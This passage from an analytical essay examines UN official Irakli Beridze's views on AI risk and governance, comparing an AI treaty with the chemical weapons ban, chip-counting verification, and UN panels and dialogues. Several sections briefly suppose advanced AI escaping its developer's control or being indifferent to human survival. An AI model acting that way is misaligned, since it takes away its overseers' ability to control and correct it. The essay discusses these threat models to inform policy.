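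Beridze has said much less about advanced AI. He raised existential risk as a question in his 2016 talk to the OPCW and answered it most clearly in the Forbes Georgia interview. He said that earlier machines replaced physical force, as cars replaced horses, but that there was now a danger of machines replacing intellect. If AI replaced human intelligence completely, there would be "no more need for humans". He thought this was "very much feasible", but that people were "still very far from that".

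Beridze's concern, the possibility that people will no longer be useful, differs somewhat from the one Bostrom brought to the UN in 2015, that people will lose control of what they have built. People could stop being useful even if machines obeyed them perfectly. Beridze proposed laws and ethical standards from design to implementation, which might help with either problem, but he didn't say how a standard would help people control a system more capable than those enforcing it.

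His timing is also hard to reconcile with his forecast about work. If robots with AI can do almost all tasks in 20 years, the complete replacement of human intellect can't be much further away. He may have meant that the last few tasks would be the hardest, or he may have been speaking loosely in a magazine interview.

"Very far" looks much less accurate now than when he said it. METR, which measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. These are largely software tasks, and robots still can't do much of the physical work that people do. But Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, now puts the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over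 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.

Most specialists' forecasts were also too slow. In a large 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2059. Beridze was right that it could happen at all, which many people then disputed.

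On the Launch Consulting podcast in August 2022, he listed the harms AI could do: human rights violations, then use by criminals and terrorists, and then "even long term consequences, like the existential risks". He did not elaborate, and moved straight on to the Centre's work on crime and policing. The order in which he listed the harms in a live conversation is weak evidence of his priorities, but it matches what the Centre spends its time on.

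### Which risks should come first

Some people think this order is backwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that something very powerful and indifferent to you generally destroys you, either deliberately or as a side effect. According to ForkLog, he adds that people lack the technology to align such a system with human values. In Bateman and Soares (2025), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, his co-author Nate Soares argued that the United States, China and other countries should act together to stop superintelligence. On this view, loss of control comes first because nobody could correct it after an extinction, whereas police can release someone they wrongly arrested and a bank can sometimes recover stolen money.

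The argument depends on developers soon building systems far more capable than people, and on those systems being indifferent to human survival. The first looks much more plausible now than it did when Beridze spoke in 2021. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the second, because many researchers expect to be able to train AI to care about what people want, or at least to notice in time if they have failed.

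Other critics think talk of extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors argued this in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to focus on the companies that build these systems, and on exploited workers, concentrated power and discrimination. Amandeep Singh Gill, a UN under-secretary-general, has a related view. In Kommersant's *«Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе»* ("I don't think AI can destroy humanity by itself", 2026), he points to inequality and the loss of cultural diversity, although he also discusses how states can guard against losing control of AI.

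The distraction argument is fairly weak when applied to the whole world, because governments can fund work on both wrongful arrests and the control of advanced AI, and safeguards such as testing and human oversight are useful for both. It is stronger for a small office like the Centre, which was due to open with two or three people. If one of them had spent a year on superintelligence, much of the Centre's work for police would not have been done that year.

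Beridze doesn't belong to either camp. He takes existential risk seriously enough to name it, and he discussed AGI at length in October 2025 on The Trajectory's *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?*. But his work is overwhelmingly about present harms, and his 2017 rejection of a ban or a brake is a long way from Soares's position. (He was talking about technology in general, so he might make an exception for superintelligence.)

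UNICRI's mandate explains why crime comes first at the Centre, but not why there is so little on advanced AI. Funding and the small staff probably explain more of that. The mandate is broader than the institute's name suggests, and according to Beridze's own article it includes "emerging security threats". An AI system that nobody could control would surely be one. UNICRI helped to brief UN delegates on superintelligence in 2015, and Beridze wrote that it had also studied the socioeconomic and geopolitical effects of AI.

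Beridze's Centre now has a stronger case for leaving some of the subject to others. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has set up a permanent centre on AI governance in peace and security, which could be better suited to questions about states losing control of powerful systems. But UNIDIR announced the new centre almost nine years after the agreement to open Beridze's, so it can't explain the earlier choices Beridze's Centre made.

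## What international cooperation can do about advanced AI

In a 53-minute interview released on Daniel Faggella's podcast on 10 October 2025, Beridze discussed whether the UN can help govern AGI. According to Faggella's summary for The Trajectory, Beridze draws "a stark contrast" between AI and earlier arms control: chemical weapons were narrow, outdated and in the end unwanted, whereas advanced AI is general-purpose, improving fast and wanted by everyone, which makes governing it both harder and more urgent. Those adjectives may be Faggella's rather than Beridze's, but the comparison is natural for a former OPCW official.

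### What the chemical weapons ban depends on

The Chemical Weapons Convention works because its members can define what they are banning, declare what they have, let inspectors check, and accept giving up the weapons. AI complicates each of these steps, sometimes in unexpected ways.

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not simply ban a list of substances, because some have both civilian and military uses. Chlorine, for example, disinfects drinking water but was also a weapon in the First World War. The drafters therefore defined chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its holder intends it for a permitted use and keeps only types and amounts that fit that use. This definition allows a waterworks to store tonnes of chlorine but prohibits an army from putting it in shells.

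Governments could write a similar rule for AI, which would cover a terrorist who uses a model to plan an attack but not the danger Bostrom described to the UN in 2015, because a company that loses control of its system may have had entirely peaceful purposes. A rule against that danger would have to refer to a system's capabilities, which developers can't reliably predict before they train it.

Declarations are also harder to verify for AI than for chemical weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors could measure the stocks and watch their destruction. A trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy, so deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. Declarations of large data centres would be much easier to verify, since the centres are expensive, conspicuous and use a great deal of electricity.

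An inspector could count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Telling these uses apart may require records that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. This problem is probably manageable, since chemical firms have secrets too and the Chemical Weapons Convention has procedures for protecting them during inspections. Political reluctance may be harder to overcome. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

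The biggest difference is what states are willing to give up. In 1990, before the Convention existed, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Both had nuclear weapons, and gas was of limited use against troops with protective equipment. Even so, the ban did not hold everywhere. Syria joined in 2013, and a joint UN and OPCW investigation found its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017.

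No major power regards AI as outdated. Governments want systems that discover drugs and write software, but presumably none wants a system that nobody can control, so the claim that everyone wants advanced AI is too broad. If developers could reliably build useful systems without building uncontrollable ones, uncontrollable systems would be an unwanted technology that governments could ban, as chemical weapons were.

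Beridze told Coinlive in 2023 that early in his career he had worked on chemical disarmament while trying to make the benefits of peaceful chemistry "widely available in all corners of the world". An AI agreement could similarly offer useful systems to countries that accept limits on dangerous ones. Beridze was not proposing this, and it would only work if the two kinds of system can be kept separate.

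### Stopping superintelligence by controlling chips

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nobody can keep the two apart with anything like today's techniques, so they want states to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Supporters of such a treaty propose solving the verification problem by controlling the hardware developers need to make a model, instead of inspecting the model.

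Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. Governments could register the chips, move them into known data centres and let foreign inspectors monitor them. The inspectors could work out how much computing a site could do by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run, without having to judge how intelligent a model was.

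Suppose a treaty capped each training run at 10²⁴ operations, and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the cap in about three days, while a hidden site with 100 chips would need about 290 days. Inspectors would be very unlikely to miss the larger site but might well miss the smaller one, so supporters of a treaty want the rules to cover even quite small collections of chips.

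The cap would also have to keep falling. If researchers cut the computing needed for the same result to a third each year, a training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take about 370 after three years. Treaty supporters therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods. This would be much more intrusive, because researchers can come up with ideas without a data centre, so governments would have to police what scientists study and publish.

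Supporters concede part of this. They think a treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that later advances could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. On the first crux, whether anyone can define and check dangerous development, their case is fairly good for now. Chips are better to count than models, and the Convention's history suggests that states can tolerate inspections of commercial sites. But this case weakens with time, so a government that waits for clear proof of danger may be unable to enforce the ban by then.

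### Whether the leading states would accept limits

The other crux is political. On 24 September 2025, about two weeks before the podcast appeared, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. At the same meeting, South Korea and Britain were among the countries calling for formal controls on military AI. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*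 (2026) reports.

The White House opposes global AI standards partly because it worries that Russia and China could shape them, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). That worry is reasonable for any body in which rivals vote, particularly if they might then ignore rules that American companies had to follow. It is a weaker objection to the treaty that Soares wants, which would bind China too and let inspectors check compliance. Calling a risk ideological also doesn't show that it is small.

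*Kratsios On AI*, the Lexington Institute's sympathetic account of the speech, interprets his message as being that the United States will lead the world in AI "in perpetuity". A government that expects to stay ahead forever has little reason to accept the same limits as everyone else, unless it comes to believe the technology threatens it too.

The administration accepts some restrictions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) mention in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the administration held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which led partner countries to ask for reassurance about their access to American systems. But a June 2026 executive order made early government access to new models voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. The administration wants to make its own decisions about restrictions, and so far it has not wanted standing limits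 even at home.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue's name does not show that they meant to discuss machines far more capable than people.

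A channel for incidents does much less than a limit on development would, but it is some evidence that the two governments can cooperate on AI, at least to some extent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in the summer of 1963, when they also agreed to ban most nuclear tests, although they had been negotiating about tests for years.

An agreement between the US and Chinese governments would achieve a lot. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to figures from the UN's scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. The UN can't supply this agreement, which matters most, but it could help extend it to other countries so that developers couldn't avoid it by moving.

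### What Beridze has proposed

Beridze's own proposals are much more modest than a treaty. In 2019 he and James Butcher published *What is the State of Artificial Intelligence Governance Globally?* in the journal of RUSI, a British defence institute. The paper covered initiatives by companies, governments, researchers and the UN, then looked more closely at regulation and at existing frameworks that might offer guidance. Many initiatives were already under way, but no single authority oversaw them.

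He also wanted China involved. Faggella had interviewed him once before, in March 2019, about China's strengths in AI and how countries could act together to avoid an arms race. According to the episode description from Emerj (2019), Faggella's research company, Beridze had invited Faggella to a national security event in Shanghai that the UN held with a Chinese research institute.

China now supports a large role for the UN, which makes that hope look better than it might have in 2019. China's motives are mixed, however. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain influence. China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Speakers at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that no Western country and few African ones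 had signed, and described the project as more about appearances than commitments.

Beridze has been more insistent about inequality between countries. In May 2021 he said that the "growing digital divide could be as dangerous as the climate crises", a remark quoted in the AI Asia Pacific Institute's *Irakli Beridze on a Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). At about the same time he told Forbes Georgia that some 60 countries had a national AI strategy and more than 130 did not, and that about four billion people had no internet access. He repeated the point about strategies on the Launch Consulting podcast in 2022, saying that almost two thirds of the world had none.

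The Business and Technology University's *The strategy of the AI concept is in line with international standards* describes Beridze as actively involved in drafting guiding principles for the national AI strategy of Georgia, his home country. The approach resembles that of the CBRN action plans he had promoted earlier.

A strategy is a poor measure of the divide, though, because any government can publish one without having the chips, engineers or money to carry it out. The scientific panel attributes the divide to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as to unequal access. If two countries hold about 90% of the computing power of the largest machines, the other 191 UN members have little say over the systems their citizens will use, whether or not they have a strategy.

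This supports Beridze's worry better than his count of strategies did. His comparison with climate change is harder to defend, since he gave no way to weigh one against the other. Closing the divide is also in tension with a halt, because it means spreading AI faster, while treaty supporters want to stop anyone from building its most advanced forms. The two aims are compatible only if poorer countries can get most of what they need from systems below the limit.

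Beridze prefers sectoral governance, meaning separate rules for each field in which people use AI. He predicted on the 2022 podcast that policing would be one such field, and the Toolkit is the Centre's contribution to it. This approach is attractive because police forces already answer to laws, courts and superiors, so nobody has to create an authority over AI as a whole.

There is some evidence that governments find this easier to agree on. In June 2026 the G7 leaders, including the United States, committed to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, a problem within the Centre's field. The same month, a State Department official told Nextgov that there was value in coordinating on "real-world harms", even though Washington opposed global standards.

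Sectoral rules, however, leave a large gap. They apply once somebody uses AI in a field such as policing, medicine or banking, so they would not cover a model that escapes its developer's control during training. Covering that case would require rules for the developers themselves. Beridze could call frontier AI development a sector of its own, but its rules would then look much like the general regime that sectoral governance was supposed to make unnecessary.

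### What the UN has done so far

Beridze also correctly predicted in 2022 that AI governance would become one of the dominant issues at the UN. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the two projects a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

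Beridze explained his hopes for the UN most clearly in his answers to Coinlive about cybercrime. He said the UN could give governments, companies and experts a place to share information, help states develop common standards, and provide technical assistance to countries that lacked expertise. On advanced AI, the UN has so far done well at providing a place to share information, but has done much less on standards.

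The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". This put both worries from the 2015 side event before every government, with much more scientific support than two invited speakers could provide.

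But the panel only reviews existing research. It has no inspectors, and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. That is a sensible way to keep the trust of governments that disagree. The pace of AI progress is a bigger problem. The panel reports annually, but it found that the software tasks AI agents can handle were doubling in size every four to seven months, which means they grow roughly three- to eightfold between reports.

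The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. The United States rejects global governance but still took part, though only at working level. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

Governments had priorities close to Beridze's. In the written consultations beforehand, they were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. A government could accept all four without limiting any AI system. The NYU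 Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs also acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance.

Some people want the UN to go further, though not as far as a ban. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) presents the work of an expert panel that included Bengio. The panel's proposals include a global observatory for AGI. An observatory could follow developments more closely than an annual report can, but it would need information that no UN body can currently force companies to provide.

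The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, also have to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities before a UN review that September. One speaker at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. This is close to what Beridze expected from sectoral governance, and the UN can probably do it. The General Assembly has so far mandated no further meetings of the Dialogue after the one in New York.
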